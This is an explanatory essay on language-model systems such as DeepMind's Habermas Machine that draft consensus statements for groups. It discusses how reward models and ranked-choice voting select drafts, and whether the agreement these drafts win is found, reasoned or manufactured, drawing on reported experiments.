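# AI-drafted consensus statements: do they report a group's views or change them?

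## What an AI-drafted consensus statement is, and three ways agreement on it can arise

An AI-drafted consensus statement is a short text that a language model writes for a group of people who disagree about a question. The goal is for most of them to agree to it. The members first write down their own views. The model drafts a *group statement* from these, and each member then rates how far they agree with it. This rating is the member's *endorsement*. Citizens' assemblies, public consultations and negotiations all need such texts, and a model can produce one in seconds.

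In an imaginary example, five people in Britain each write a paragraph, alone, on whether the country should lower the voting age to 16. Two are in favour because sixteen-year-olds can work and pay tax. Two are against because they think parents and teachers would sway voters so young. The fifth leans against but might reconsider if schools taught politics properly. An AI model then uses these paragraphs to draft a statement that the group wants young people to have a greater voice in public life, sees a case for votes at 16, and thinks better political education should come first. Four of the five agree with the draft. The question and the procedure come from *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024), the article on Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine.

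The four endorsements could have arisen in three ways. The draft may only have put into words what four people already thought. One of the opponents may have read the draft's argument about work and tax, found it good and changed her mind. Or "a greater voice" may mean a ballot paper to one member and a youth council to another, so that both agreed to a phrase rather than to a policy. A minister who hears that four in five agree has good reason to ask which of these happened, because agreement of the third kind is unlikely to survive a bill that sets a voting age.

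### Language models, fine-tuning and reward models

A language model is a program that predicts how a piece of text will continue. Developers train it on a huge amount of writing, and by learning to predict that writing, it learns enough grammar, facts and common ways of arguing to produce new text. Immediately after this training, it can only continue the text it is given, so if that text is five opinions on the voting age, it may well produce a sixth.

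Fine-tuning is a second, much smaller round of training that fits a model to one job. Developers collect examples of the job done well and adjust the model until its output resembles them. DeepMind used earlier machine-written group statements that participants had rated highly for quality. In *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022) warn that the model's statements may therefore reflect the views of the people who took part in the training, in addition to any bias from the text used in the first round.

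A reward model takes in the question, one person's opinion and a candidate statement, and returns a number that is higher the more likely that person is to agree with the statement. To train it, developers ask participants to rate several statements on the same question, then adjust the model until, for each pair of statements, it gives a higher number to the one the participant preferred. A system can then draft many candidates, use the reward model to predict how each member would rank them, and pick a winner by a *social choice rule*, a fixed procedure that turns several people's rankings into one collective choice.

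The process is designed to produce statements with high predicted agreement, a measure that does not distinguish between statements people like because they match their views and statements people like because they are well written. Bakker and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know exactly why participants prefer their system's statements, which may simply be more sensible or better written than the alternatives.

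### Consensus, compromise and common ground

A group statement might express a consensus or a compromise, which Zanetti (2011), in *Justice, Peace and Compromise*, distinguishes by what happens to people's convictions. In a consensus, people who held different positions have changed them and now share a conviction. In a compromise, each side keeps its own judgement but accepts an option it does not think best, because a decision cannot wait or further conflict would do too much harm. Each side's support therefore lasts only as long as the other side keeps pressing for something else. Her example is German abortion law, under which an abortion in the first three months is unlawful but goes unpunished if the woman has first had counselling. Liberals and conservatives can both accept this law without thinking it right. A compromise on the voting age might be to allow voting at 16 in local elections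 only.

Bakker and colleagues use "consensus" more loosely, to mean that a large fraction of a group agrees on a topic or a course of action. Their definition doesn't require anyone's convictions to have changed, so a text can be a consensus in their sense and a compromise in Zanetti's.

The term "common ground" comes from the philosophy of language. In *Common Ground*, Stalnaker (2002) defines a proposition as common ground in a group if all the members accept it for the purpose of the conversation, all believe that all accept it, all believe that all believe this, and so on. People can accept a proposition, meaning treat it as true, for reasons other than believing it. For example, Alice tells Bob at a party that the man drinking a martini is a philosopher. Bob knows that the glass holds mineral water, but he doesn't correct her because he can see whom she means. It is now common ground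 between them that the man is drinking a martini, although Bob does not believe it.

*Finding common ground* (Morrissey and Boswell, 2020) brought this idea into democratic theory. Many theorists of deliberation had given up on consensus as unrealistic, and the paper proposed a shared pool of agreed information as the standard instead. Tessler and colleagues take the term "common ground" from it. For the voting-age group, the common ground might be that sixteen-year-olds can hold jobs and that schools teach too little politics, even if members split three to two on the voting age. An endorsement rating covers only part of Stalnaker's definition, because it records what one member accepts but not what that member believes about the others.

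### Endorsing a text and holding a position

The DeepMind experiments measured what members believed separately from what they accepted. As well as endorsements, members gave a *position rating* of a plain sentence such as "We should lower the voting age to 16", on a seven-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". In the 2023 experiments they gave this rating before and after the whole session, and the change between the two is the member's *opinion shift*. A member can endorse a group statement warmly and show no shift. Tessler and colleagues say that someone may endorse a statement as the outcome of a fair process, a record of "settled disagreement", without agreeing with all of it.

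They also use the position ratings to compute *group agreement*, the gap in percentage points between the shares of members on each side. A group that splits three to two has a group agreement of 60 − 40 = 20, and one that splits four to one has 80 − 20 = 60. In a group of five, a single person who crosses the middle of the scale can therefore add 40 points, while a member who moves from "strongly disagree" to "somewhat disagree" adds nothing. If a majority of three to two in favour becomes a majority of three to two against, group agreement is still 20, although the group has reversed its view. The figure is useful for telling whether a group has come together, but not why.

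### From the single negotiating text to the Habermas Machine

Human mediators worked with a common draft long before machines did. In a procedure called the single negotiating text, the mediator listens to each side, writes one draft and asks both sides to criticize it. The mediator keeps revising the draft and asking for criticism until no further improvement seems possible, and only then asks the parties to accept or reject it. American mediators used this procedure with the Egyptian and Israeli delegations at Camp David in 1978. When the mediator meets each party in private and the parties do not talk to each other, the practice is called *caucus mediation*, and Tessler and colleagues based their system on it.

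AI-drafted consensus statements also have roots in opinion research. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, trace this history from the polls of the 1930s, which collect quick answers to fixed questions, to deliberative polls, in which a random sample of citizens answers questions, studies and discusses the issue, and then answers again. Deliberative polls capture more considered opinions, but the organisers still choose the options. Polis, an online platform of the 2010s, removed that limit by letting participants write short statements and vote on one another's. Community Notes, which Twitter started in January 2021 under the name Birdwatch, applies a related idea to notes that users attach to misleading posts. Both systems, which in their basic form do not generate text, favour texts that win approval from people who otherwise disagree, a method known as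 *bridging-based ranking*.

Language models made it possible to draft a new text instead of choosing among existing ones. DeepMind's 2022 consensus model, by Bakker and colleagues, took the opinions of three to five people and produced candidate statements for them. Much the same team tested its successor, the Habermas Machine, between January and August 2023 and published the experiments in *Science* in October 2024. The Habermas Machine chooses a statement by simulating an election instead of averaging predicted scores, and it adds a round in which members criticise the winning statement and the machine revises it. Both systems ran on Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model that is now several generations old. The machine is named after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas (1929–2026), who held that rational people who deliberate under ideal conditions will come to agree.

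People want such a machine because of an old difficulty in democratic practice. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes it using the work of the political scientist James Fishkin, who argues that equality, mass participation and careful deliberation get in one another's way. A general election gives everyone an equal vote but doesn't require anyone to deliberate. In a citizens' assembly, people deliberate on equal terms, but only a few can take part. If a machine could mediate among thousands, the three aims might no longer conflict, provided that the result is real agreement.

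### Found, reasoned and manufactured agreement

Agreement on a group statement can come about in three ways, and each should leave different traces in the data.

*Found agreement* is agreement on a statement that expresses views the members already held. It requires only that individuals' views overlap before drafting starts, not that there is a single "will of the group", which Revel and Pénigaud doubt can exist apart from the procedures that represent it. If the voting-age group found its agreement, nobody's position rating needs to move, since nobody needed persuading. Two drafters who work independently from the same five paragraphs should write much the same statement, because both are describing the same overlap. This test needs different kinds of drafter, since two copies of one model may write alike regardless of the input. A member whose paragraph never reached the drafter should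 also be more likely to dissent. Bakker and colleagues could test for this dissent because their system silently left out up to two members' opinions when drafting some of the statements, and all the members rated the results.

Members reach *reasoned agreement* when they consider one another's reasons and change their minds because of them. This kind of agreement is closest to what Habermas had in mind. The opponent who was persuaded by the argument about work and tax would have kept her position if nobody had made that argument. She should still hold her new view weeks later, when she has forgotten the wording of the draft. She should also reach the same view if a human mediator or another model does the drafting, as long as they pass on the same reasons.

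Caucus mediation makes the last of these predictions hard to test. In the Habermas Machine's standard procedure, members never read one another's paragraphs, so they learn each other's reasons only through the draft, in the drafter's words and with the drafter's emphasis. A member who changes position may be responding to a reason, to how it was presented, or to both.

*Manufactured agreement* is agreement that comes from wording, order, pressure or the drafter's slant rather than from people's prior views or from reasons. It can arise even if nobody intends it. A system that searches for the text with the highest predicted endorsement may settle on vague phrases merely because they offend no one. Order can also produce agreement. Tessler and colleagues saw a risk that members would prefer a revised statement only because it came later and they had put effort into it, so they ran a separate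 experiment to check. If the drafter's slant is producing the agreement, members' opinions should shift towards votes at 16 after a draft that leans that way, and shift back after one that leans against. Incompatible drafts, one for lowering the age and one for keeping it at 18, should get about equal support from the same five people. The agreement may also fade once the text is out of sight, though people sometimes stand by a statement because they have signed it.

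These signs are not equally strong evidence. Stable position ratings are expected with found agreement, but they are just as compatible with members approving a smoothly worded paragraph while keeping their earlier views. Fading is also weak evidence, since people forget good reasons too. Comparing rival drafts provides stronger evidence, because if a group would have endorsed the opposite text as readily, its endorsement of the text it saw is little evidence of its views.

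One process can produce all three kinds of agreement, even in a single paragraph. In the voting-age draft, the sentence on political education may record what everybody already believed, the case for votes at 16 may have changed one member's mind, and members may have approved "a greater voice" because the phrase means nothing in particular. A real session on compulsory voting is harder to classify. As the explainer *habermas machine* on the web forum LessWrong recounts, the statement that won the first vote leaned against compulsion and proposed that the government spend money on non-coercive ways to raise turnout, an idea that none of the participants had brought up. They may already have held this view without thinking to write it down. They may have first seen the idea in the draft and judged it sensible, in which case they changed their minds for a reason that came from the machine rather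 than from one another. Or they may have liked it because it let them avoid arguing about whether the state should fine people who don't vote.

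## How a language model drafts a statement for a group

In the Habermas Machine, a generative model writes draft statements, and a reward model and a social choice rule pick the leading ones. The group's members then vote on those drafts under the same rule. Revel and Pénigaud point out that language models in such a system both write the statements and infer the preferences used to choose between them.

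### One question, from private opinion to final vote

In the 2023 experiments, Tessler and colleagues had groups of about five people work through three questions in an hour, spending roughly fifteen minutes on each. Each member first had five minutes to write an opinion in private. Opinions could be 10 to 200 words long and averaged 65, enough for a position and a reason or two. The members knew an algorithm would write the group statements.

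The generative model received the question and all the opinions, then produced many drafts (32, for example). A language model chooses each next word partly at random, so the same five opinions yield a different text each time. The reward model scored every draft against each member's opinion, which produced five predicted rankings. The machine combined these rankings and sent the group a few of the top drafts.

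Members rated how strongly they endorsed each of these drafts and, separately, how good its argument was. They also ranked the drafts, and the rankings determined a winner. Each member then wrote a private critique of the winning draft. In the voting-age group, an opponent might have written that the draft took her worry about parental influence too lightly. The machine used the critiques, the original opinions and the winning draft to write new drafts, then ran its simulated election again. Members rated and ranked the revised statements, then chose between the two rounds' winners. The procedure allows further rounds of critique, but the experiments stopped after one.

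The human vote corrects some of the machine's mistakes about what members want, but not all of them, because voters never see a draft that the reward model wrongly ranks near the bottom.

### What each model learned from

DeepMind fine-tuned both models on data from 2,110 people in the UK. It trained the generative model on statements rated highly for quality, and the reward model on participants' rankings of statements on the same question.

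For the 2022 predecessor, Bakker and colleagues chose the generative model's training examples by quality and ignored agreement, because they wanted drafts with a range of stances for the reward model to choose between. To train the reward model, they had each participant rate six drafts, which gives fifteen pairs. They discarded pairs whose ratings were a point or less apart, and all ratings from participants who contradicted themselves when they rated the same statements again. That left 10,434 pairs.

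In the standard form of this training, the model gives draft A a score *r*(A) and draft B a score *r*(B), and the predicted probability that the person prefers A is

1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))).

If two statements have equal scores for a person, the predicted probability that the person chooses either one is 50 per cent. It rises to 73 per cent for a statement that leads by one point and 88 per cent for one that leads by two. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the choices people made. It uses only the gap between two scores for the same person, so it does not ensure that a score of 3 means the same for one member as for another.

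### Counting the rankings by the Schulze method

To combine the rankings, the Habermas Machine uses the Schulze method, a form of ranked-choice voting that compares the candidates two at a time. Suppose that the voting-age group has three drafts before it. "Lower now" gives the vote to everybody at 16. "Local first" does so for local elections only, and "Keep 18" leaves the law alone but asks schools to teach more politics. The five rankings are these:

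| Members | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two members | Lower now | Local first | Keep 18 |
| One member | Local first | Keep 18 | Lower now |
| Two members | Keep 18 | Local first | Lower now |

Three of the five members prefer Local first to Lower now, and three prefer it to Keep 18. It therefore beats each rival by 3 to 2 and wins, although a count of first choices would have put it last because it is the first choice of only one member.

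Majorities can also run in a circle. In a group of seven, for example, Lower now might beat Local first by 5 to 2, Local first might beat Keep 18 by 5 to 2, and Keep 18 might beat Lower now by 4 to 3. (This can happen if a couple of members want no change but think a half-measure is worst of all.) Every draft loses to another, so the Schulze method looks at chains of victories and gives each chain the strength of its narrowest victory. The chain from Lower now to Keep 18 runs through Local first, with 5 votes at each step, so its strength is 5. The only chain in the opposite direction is Keep 18's direct victory, with a strength of 4. Lower now therefore ranks above Keep 18 even though it lost their direct contest. It also ranks above Local first, by 5 to 4, and wins. In effect, the method overrides the narrowest majority in the circle. In a group of five with three drafts, a circle always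 leaves a tie for first place if nobody ranks two drafts equal.

### Near-copies and the independence of clones

DeepMind wanted a rule with a property called independence of clones. Two drafts are clones if every member ranks them next to each other, as people tend to do with two wordings of one idea. Under such a rule, adding another wording of an idea neither helps nor harms that idea.

Many familiar rules lack the property. Suppose three members prefer Local first and two prefer Keep 18, and the generative model writes three versions of Local first. If each of Local first's supporters has a different favourite version, a count of first choices gives each version one vote, and Keep 18 wins with two.

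Copies can also help an idea win. Suppose the rule gives two points for a first place, one for a second and none for a third, and the model writes one version of Local first and two of Keep 18. Everybody ranks one version of Keep 18 just below the other. Local first gets two points from each of its three supporters, for a total of 6. The higher-ranked version of Keep 18 gets one point from each of those three and two from each of the other two members, for a total of 7, so the minority's draft wins. Under the Schulze method, Local first still beats every version of Keep 18 by 3 to 2, however many the model writes.

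This matters a great deal when one model writes all the candidates from the same five paragraphs. Tessler and colleagues (2026) report that the system had no special mechanism for making the drafts diverse and only blocked exact duplicates. A batch of 32 might therefore contain twenty phrasings of one compromise. Independence of clones keeps that repetition from giving the compromise an advantage, but it can't add an idea that is missing from the batch.

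### The 2022 predecessor: the average member and the worst-off member

The 2022 system sampled 16 drafts and chose between them by arithmetic on the predicted scores. Bakker and colleagues used a family of formulas from welfare economics, called social welfare functions, that turn the scores *u*₁ to *u*ₙ of *n* members into one number for the group:

*W* = [ (*u*₁^(1−α) + … + *u*ₙ^(1−α)) / *n* ]^(1/(1−α)).

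The parameter α sets how much inequality between members counts against a draft. At α = 0 the formula is the plain average, which is the utilitarian choice. As α grows, low scores count for more, until at infinity only the lowest score counts. This is the Rawlsian choice, named after the philosopher John Rawls, who judged arrangements by how the worst-off fare. At α = 1 the formula would divide by zero, so the geometric mean (the *n*th root of the product of the *n* scores) replaces it.

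With invented scores from 1 to 7 for a group of five, each of the three rules picks a different draft:

| Draft | Predicted scores | Average | Geometric mean | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower now | 7, 7, 7, 6, 1 | **5.6** | 4.6 | 1 |
| Local first | 7, 6, 6, 5, 3 | 5.4 | **5.2** | 3 |
| More political education | 5, 5, 5, 5, 4 | 4.8 | 4.8 | **4** |

The utilitarian rule picks the draft that four members love and one detests, while the Rawlsian rule picks a draft that avoids the question of the voting age, so nobody much minds it.

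In practice, the choice of formula made no reliable difference. Bakker and colleagues generated statements under all three rules and had people rate them, and no rule's statements did reliably better on the measure that rule was meant to maximise. In the only statistically significant comparison, the lowest rating in the group was higher for the utilitarian statements than for the Rawlsian ones, which were chosen to raise it. The team suggests that the utilitarian statements already pleased the most sceptical members, which left little room for the rules to produce different results. Errors in the predicted scores may also have contributed. If one member's predicted scores are wrongly lower than everyone else's, the Rawlsian rule will keep choosing statements to suit that member, even when someone else is less content.

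Any such formula assumes that one person's 6 can be compared with another's 3. Bakker and colleagues made this assumption for simplicity, but Tessler and colleagues call it questionable and add that such formulas may reward people who exaggerate how much they like or dislike an option. Rankings avoid both problems, which is a reason for the later system to hold an election. But rankings discard strength of feeling, so in the Schulze count a member who slightly prefers one draft has the same weight as a member who can't bear the other.

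### What the system optimises, and which part does most of the work

Both DeepMind systems select drafts that they predict the group's members will endorse, and neither scores a draft on whether it reports their opinions correctly. Accuracy often helps a draft, since people tend to reject a text that misstates their view, but it affects the selection only by raising predicted approval.

A statement can appeal to most of a group and still misreport its members' views, as an example that Bakker and colleagues picked at random from the questions that divided a group suggests. Five people wrote about whether the government should subsidise house prices. Four were in favour, some with conditions about budgets, wages or employment, and one was flatly against. The statement that the 2022 system selected opens by saying that "we" believe in subsidies. The rest is one member's paragraph, copied word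 for word, including "I wouldn't want this to be seen as a handout to the idle." The copied paragraph may well have appealed to most of the group, but the statement is a poor report of what the five people think, because it omits the objector and attributes one person's worry about idleness to everyone.

The 2022 prompt also framed the task as writing the kind of text a debate might have ended with, rather than as reporting the members' views. It introduced the members as a citizens' jury, and the model had to continue from the words "After a good debate, the citizen's jury came to the following consensus view", although the members had held no debate.

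DeepMind tested which parts of the Habermas Machine produced the endorsements by running ablations, experiments that remove one part of a system and measure what is lost. The simulated election, meaning the reward model together with the counting rule, contributed most to high endorsement. The 2022 data fit this result for unanimity, but fine-tuning the writer raised average agreement more than selection did. On questions that split the group, the full system produced a statement that every member at least somewhat agreed with in 40.8 per cent of rounds. The figure was 31.9 per cent for the same fine-tuned writer without selection by the reward model, and 31.6 or 33.8 per cent, depending on the prompt, for Chinchilla with no fine-tuning. Fine-tuning alone therefore did not increase unanimity. The system had to search through many drafts to win over the last dissenters, so high endorsement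 partly reflects how well it searched.

DeepMind also compared its fine-tuned Chinchilla with a prompted version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger Google model from 2024. Tessler and colleagues found evidence that the smaller, older model performed better. In their 2026 paper, they attribute this mainly to the reward model, which had learned from human preference data collected for this task. Similarly, in the 2022 experiments, a fine-tuned model with 1.4 billion parameters beat prompted Chinchilla, which has 70 billion, about three times in four. The comparison with Gemini is evidence for the value of training on people's actual rankings, but it is weak evidence of how a prompted model would do in 2026, because Gemini 1.5 Pro is now several generations old.

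### Where predicting members breaks down

Because the simulated election matters so much, errors in the predicted votes matter too. In a revised version of their 2023 paper *Generative Social Choice*, Fish, Gölz and colleagues measured how accurately OpenAI's GPT-4o can make such predictions. They gave the model a participant's written answers about abortion policy, along with the participant's ratings of four statements and the reasons for each rating, and had it predict the rating of a fifth statement. Its predictions were off by 0.93 points on average on a seven-point scale. When the researchers compared two predictions for the same participant, the order was right 87.4 per cent of the time. The Habermas Machine's reward model had far less information about each member, only a single paragraph.

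Tessler and colleagues warn that a reward model may also make more errors about people who write in non-standard English or struggle to put their views into words. These people would then have less influence on the statement without knowing it. They suggest showing members the predictions made about them and letting them correct mistakes, or having the system ask a question when a prediction is uncertain.

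A more ambitious use of prediction is to simulate how people would change their minds. Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, tested this on 391 people in the UK. Each person gave their stance on a topic such as universal basic income, read three Reddit comments about it, gave their stance again and ranked the comments by how convincing they were. Six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, then simulated each participant. When the models were given the person's true starting stance, five of the six showed no systematic lean in either direction, although they were typically off by 0.6 to 0.8 points on a five-point scale. All six failed when they had to infer the starting stance from demographic and personality data.

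That supports the Habermas Machine's design, which asks people for their views instead of inferring them from age and education. Other findings are less encouraging for simulating deliberation. The models tended to place people too close to neutral, and their simulated participants changed their views more often than the real ones did, but by smaller steps. The models' rankings of the comments were unrelated to the participants' own, with correlations between −0.04 and 0.02, where 1 would mean the same order every time. A model may therefore predict a person's final view fairly well but fail to predict which reason would persuade her, and reasoned agreement depends on those reasons.

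Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, simulated 100 real groups from an existing collection of chats, using one AI agent for each participant. The groups had discussed the Wason card puzzle, in which people see four cards and a rule about them and must say which cards they would turn over to test the rule. Each agent started with the answer its participant had given before the discussion, and the agents then discussed the puzzle.

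Human and agent groups are hard to compare because a fifth of the human participants never posted anything, while nearly all the agents did. Of the 45 human groups in which everyone posted, 51.1 per cent ended with identical answers. The figure for agent groups was 85.2 per cent with a model in ordinary chat mode and 95.6 per cent with the same model in reasoning mode. When Shao replaced the letters and numbers on the cards with neutral words, so that the model could not recall the well-known solution, 98.7 per cent of the reasoning-mode groups still agreed, and 74 per cent of all the groups agreed on a wrong answer.

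When Shao hid the agents' messages from one another, full agreement fell from 87 to 31 per cent in chat mode, but only from 100 to 91 per cent in reasoning mode. The agents in reasoning mode were copies of one model and mostly reached the same answer alone, so their agreement seems to have depended little on exchanging reasons. The task was a logic puzzle with a correct solution. Shao reports that on a subjective task the simulated groups agreed too little, so the direction of the error may depend on the question. The Habermas Machine also differs from these simulations because it only predicts how people would rank texts and does not simulate discussion. The finding is still a serious warning against replacing the members altogether.

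### Habermolt: agents that deliberate for absent people

*HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website, Habermolt, that goes some way towards doing so. Michiel Bakker, who worked on both DeepMind systems, is a co-author. On the site, an AI agent interviews its user and keeps what it learns in a written memory. The agent looks through the open deliberations at intervals the user has set and joins those for which its memory seems sufficient. It writes an opinion in the user's name, may propose a group statement of its own, and ranks all the proposals. The Schulze method then picks the winner. When a new proposal arrives, the site places it in the middle of every existing ranking until the agents return to move it up or down, so a deliberation never has to end. Users can edit anything their agent has written, and a weekly email shows them the contribution most likely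 to misrepresent them.

By May 2026 the site had 159 agents, 140 deliberations and 2,404 opinions. Low and colleagues measured how similar the opinions within a deliberation were, on a scale where 1 means the same direction of meaning. Opinions that agents wrote from memory scored 0.745, while those that followed an interview on the topic scored 0.649, though there were only 33 of these. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions written from memory began with the same phrase. Opinions were just as alike when they came from agents that users ran on their own systems, presumably with a wider mix of models, and longer memories did not make opinions more distinctive. These results suggest that the agents were partly writing what language models tend to write about a topic. If so, agreement among the agents would look like existing agreement among people, even if nobody had held the view.

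The safeguard against this is that users can correct the opinions their agents submit, but few do. Of the 91 people whose agents had submitted an opinion on the site, 8 had ever revised one.

Low and colleagues also compared ten ways of producing a statement from the same opinions, in ten deliberations. They concluded that statements the agents recognise as their own tend to be vague, while statements specific enough to act on lose support. Habermolt's own election was the most representative method, but two AI judges gave it only 2.2 and 1.5 out of 5 for being actionable. They gave a single model told to be specific 3.9 and 2.9. The trade-off is plausible, but the evidence is weak because no humans judged the statements and the AI judges disagreed widely. In head-to-head comparisons with a plain summary, one judge found the specific statement more representative only 26 per cent of the time,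 and the other 87 per cent. A different method of counting the same rankings gave nearly the same results as Schulze, so the choice of counting method may matter less than having rankings to count.

### Several statements instead of one

Fish and colleagues avoid the pressure to be vague by producing several statements instead of one. Their approach, generative social choice, returns a short list of statements, called a slate. Each statement sets out a complete viewpoint and represents an equal share of the group. With 100 people and five statements, each statement represents 20 people.

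They define a fair slate as one that satisfies balanced justified representation. Each of *n* people is matched to one of the slate's *k* statements, so that every statement has about *n*/*k* people. The slate fails if some group of at least *n*/*k* people would all rate some statement, on the slate or not, at or above a certain level, while each rates their own matched statement below that level. In other words, if a group is large enough to deserve a statement and agrees enough to share one, at least one member must be matched to a statement that they rate at or above that level.

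A simple procedure meets the condition if a language model can perfectly predict how a given person would rate a given statement and can write the best possible statement for part of a group. The procedure finds the *n*/*k* people and the statement that make the lowest rating among those people as high as possible. It adds the statement to the slate, sets those people aside and repeats the search with the rest. In the voting-age group, a slate of two would have to cover three people and then two. The first statement might oppose votes at 16 until schools teach politics properly, which suits the two opponents and the waverer. The second could then say without hedging that people who work and pay tax at 16 should vote at 16, and neither statement would need a phrase like "a greater voice".

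Fish and colleagues found that GPT-4o wrote good statements for a group of like-minded people but was bad at identifying such groups, so they used a clustering algorithm for that step. They then tested the whole process on abortion policy. They generated five statements from the opinions of 100 US residents, asked a new sample of 100 to rate them, and matched each statement to a fifth of the new sample. Of these 100 people, 84 said that their matched statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", the top two of seven levels, and only one chose a level below "well". These figures are not comparable with endorsements of a single group statement, because each person needs to like only one of the five.

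The two approaches also handle large groups differently. The Habermas Machine has only worked with groups of up to five, and Tessler and colleagues expect that optimising one statement for a very large group could produce something short and bland. They propose dividing 1,000 residents into 100 virtual tables of ten, finding a statement for each table, then looking for agreement among clusters of tables, and finally among the clusters. For slates, Fish and colleagues proved that a random sample of people can be enough for the writing step. With a permitted failure probability δ, the required sample grows in proportion to *k*⁴(*d* + log(*k*/δ)), which does not depend on the size of the population. The number *d* measures how complex opinions are. It is the size of the largest set of people for which every possible subset has some statement that appeals to its members and to nobody else in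 the set. If opinions had no structure, *d* would have no limit and sampling would fail, but real opinions about abortion or the voting age follow recognisable patterns. Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) later built PROSE, an engine for producing such slates, in a sequel also titled *Generative Social Choice*.

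## How closely the statements match what members think

### Human mediators and the members' own words

Participants in DeepMind's experiments somewhat preferred the Habermas Machine's statements to those of human mediators. Tessler and colleagues recruited 439 people for 75 groups of six and randomly picked one person in each group as mediator. The mediators received training in writing group statements and could raise their pay by about half through bonuses for each statement the group liked best. In every round, the other members read one statement from the mediator and one from the machine. They preferred the machine's 56 per cent of the time and the mediator's 44 per cent. They also endorsed the machine's statements more strongly. The odds that an endorsement reached any given point on the scale were 36 per cent higher for the machine's statements than for the mediator's.

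The machine's lead over the mediators is modest, and the mediators were amateurs. Each took several minutes to write one text, while the machine could choose from many drafts. But the machine did not have its second round, because this experiment had no critiques. The mediators' bonus and the machine's method of selecting drafts both favored texts that members approved of. The result therefore shows which was better at winning approval, and it reflects accuracy only as far as members rewarded accuracy.

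Length explains part of the machine's advantage. Members ranked and rated longer statements higher, and the machine's statements averaged 126 words while the mediators' averaged 105, even though the team had run several pilot tests to find ways to get mediators to write more. Members still endorsed the machine's statements more strongly when the analysis controlled for length.

A separate set of 155 raters, who had no stake in the outcome, provides a better check on accuracy. They judged the statements on nine qualities and found the machine's clearer, more informative and less illogical. They also thought the machine's statements captured the majority's view better and looked less like the writer's own opinion, but both differences were only just statistically significant, and with nine qualities tested, one such result could easily arise by chance. The raters saw no significant difference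 between the two drafters in whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view. The summary printed with the article lists "perceived fairness" among the machine's advantages, but the closest support for that is the finding about the writer's own opinion.

Comparing a group statement with a text written by one of the members is a harder test. In the 2022 experiments, Bakker and colleagues found that participants preferred the best model's statements to the best human-written opinions more than 65 per cent of the time. Tessler and colleagues had members choose the text that best expressed their current view at the end of each round. Members chose the final group statement in 66.6 per cent of rounds and their own original opinion in 33.3 per cent.

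Some of the people who chose a machine's paragraph over their own words to express what they think may have changed their minds after writing their own. In that case, the statement matched a view it had helped to form. Others may have preferred a polished text to something they had typed in five minutes.

### What the critiques add

Members also preferred the revised statements to the initial ones. In three sets of groups, with 1,692 participants in total, they chose the revised winner over the initial winner 68, 64 and 66 per cent of the time. The preference held when the analysis allowed for length, and also in a sample of 200 people chosen to represent the UK population.

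DeepMind ran its separate experiment, with 245 people in 50 groups, to check that this preference did not come merely from order and effort. Everyone wrote critiques of the winning statement as usual, then rated and ranked new statements. Some of these came from a machine that had received their critiques, and others from one that had not.

Both kinds of statement came at the same stage of the session and after the same amount of effort, so neither factor could favour one kind. Members still ranked the statements that drew on their critiques higher, and again length did not account for the difference. This rules out one form of manufactured agreement, in which people approve a revision merely because it is a revision. It also shows that what members write affects how much they like the result.

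The control doesn't show how the critiques have their effect. In the voting-age group, an opponent might complain that the draft gave too little weight to her worry about parental influence. The revised draft could meet this complaint by requiring schools to teach politics for two years before anyone votes at 16. Or it could just add a sentence that "recognises concerns about parental influence" and leave the proposal unchanged. She might rank either revision above a draft that didn't respond to her complaint, and both would count as successes in the experiment.

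### Leaving out a member's opinion

A fluent, reasonable paragraph about the voting age might please most groups, whatever their members had written. To test whether a statement depends on a particular group's views, researchers have to change the opinions that go into it. Bakker and colleagues did this by withholding some members' opinions from the model. Those members were more likely to dissent, although they did not know which statements had left them out.

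Leaving out one member's paragraph is the most direct test of whether a statement reflects its inputs, because it changes the input and keeps the question and the group the same. The omission should make little or no difference to that member if the statements are generic, or if someone else in the group wrote much the same thing. If members do notice a difference, that suggests they contributed something the model could not get from the others.

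The test shows that a statement depends on a member's opinion, but not that it reports the opinion correctly. When an opinion was omitted, the system drafted the statement without it and presumably also left it out of the predicted scores used to choose the draft. Included members may therefore have agreed more because the system chose a draft to suit them.

A consensus statement can use everyone's words and still get their conclusions wrong, as in an example that Bakker and colleagues picked at random from the statements on divisive questions. Three people wrote about whether to lower speed limits. The first was content with the higher limits but wanted some of the lower ones, such as 30 mph in built-up areas, reduced and better enforced. The second wanted lower limits because fast driving wastes fuel, pollutes the air and kills people. The third thought the limits were mostly fine and was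 glad they were lower near schools.

The model's statement says that speed limits are "currently appropriate". It recommends stricter enforcement, particularly near schools, and more education about the effects of driving fast, "such as the effects on fuel efficiency and pollution". Two of the three people had wanted at least some limits lowered, but the statement doesn't recommend lowering any. It includes the second person's reasons as topics for an education campaign that nobody had suggested. The model would have had no obvious reason to mention pollution without his paragraph, so the statement does depend on his opinion. He may even have recognised his points and approved of the statement, although it opposes what he argued for.

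### How much weight the majority and the minority get

Tessler and colleagues used a text embedding to measure where a statement falls between the two sides of a group. An embedding turns text into a list of numbers (768 here), so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. For each question, the team embedded one sentence in favour, such as "Yes, I agree. We should raise taxes", and one against. They then measured where each opinion and group statement fell along the line between the two embeddings, from opposition to support.

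If *y* is the embedding of the sentence in favour and *n* that of the sentence against, the position of a text with embedding *x* can be written as

*s*(*x*) = (*x* − *n*) · (*y* − *n*) / |*y* − *n*|².

The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results. On this scale, the sentence against scores 0 and the sentence in favour scores 1. Of the group statements, 96 per cent scored between the most opposed and the most supportive opinion in the group.

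The team then estimated how strongly each side had pulled the statement towards itself. In simplified form, the minority's weight is the number *w* for which

statement's score = *w* × minority's average score + (1 − *w*) × majority's average score.

Suppose the two supporters of votes at 16 average 0.8 and the three other members average 0.3. The minority is two people in five, so a statement that gave every member equal weight would give the minority a weight of *w* = 0.4 and score 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.50. A statement that scored 0.55 would give the two supporters as much weight as the other three together.

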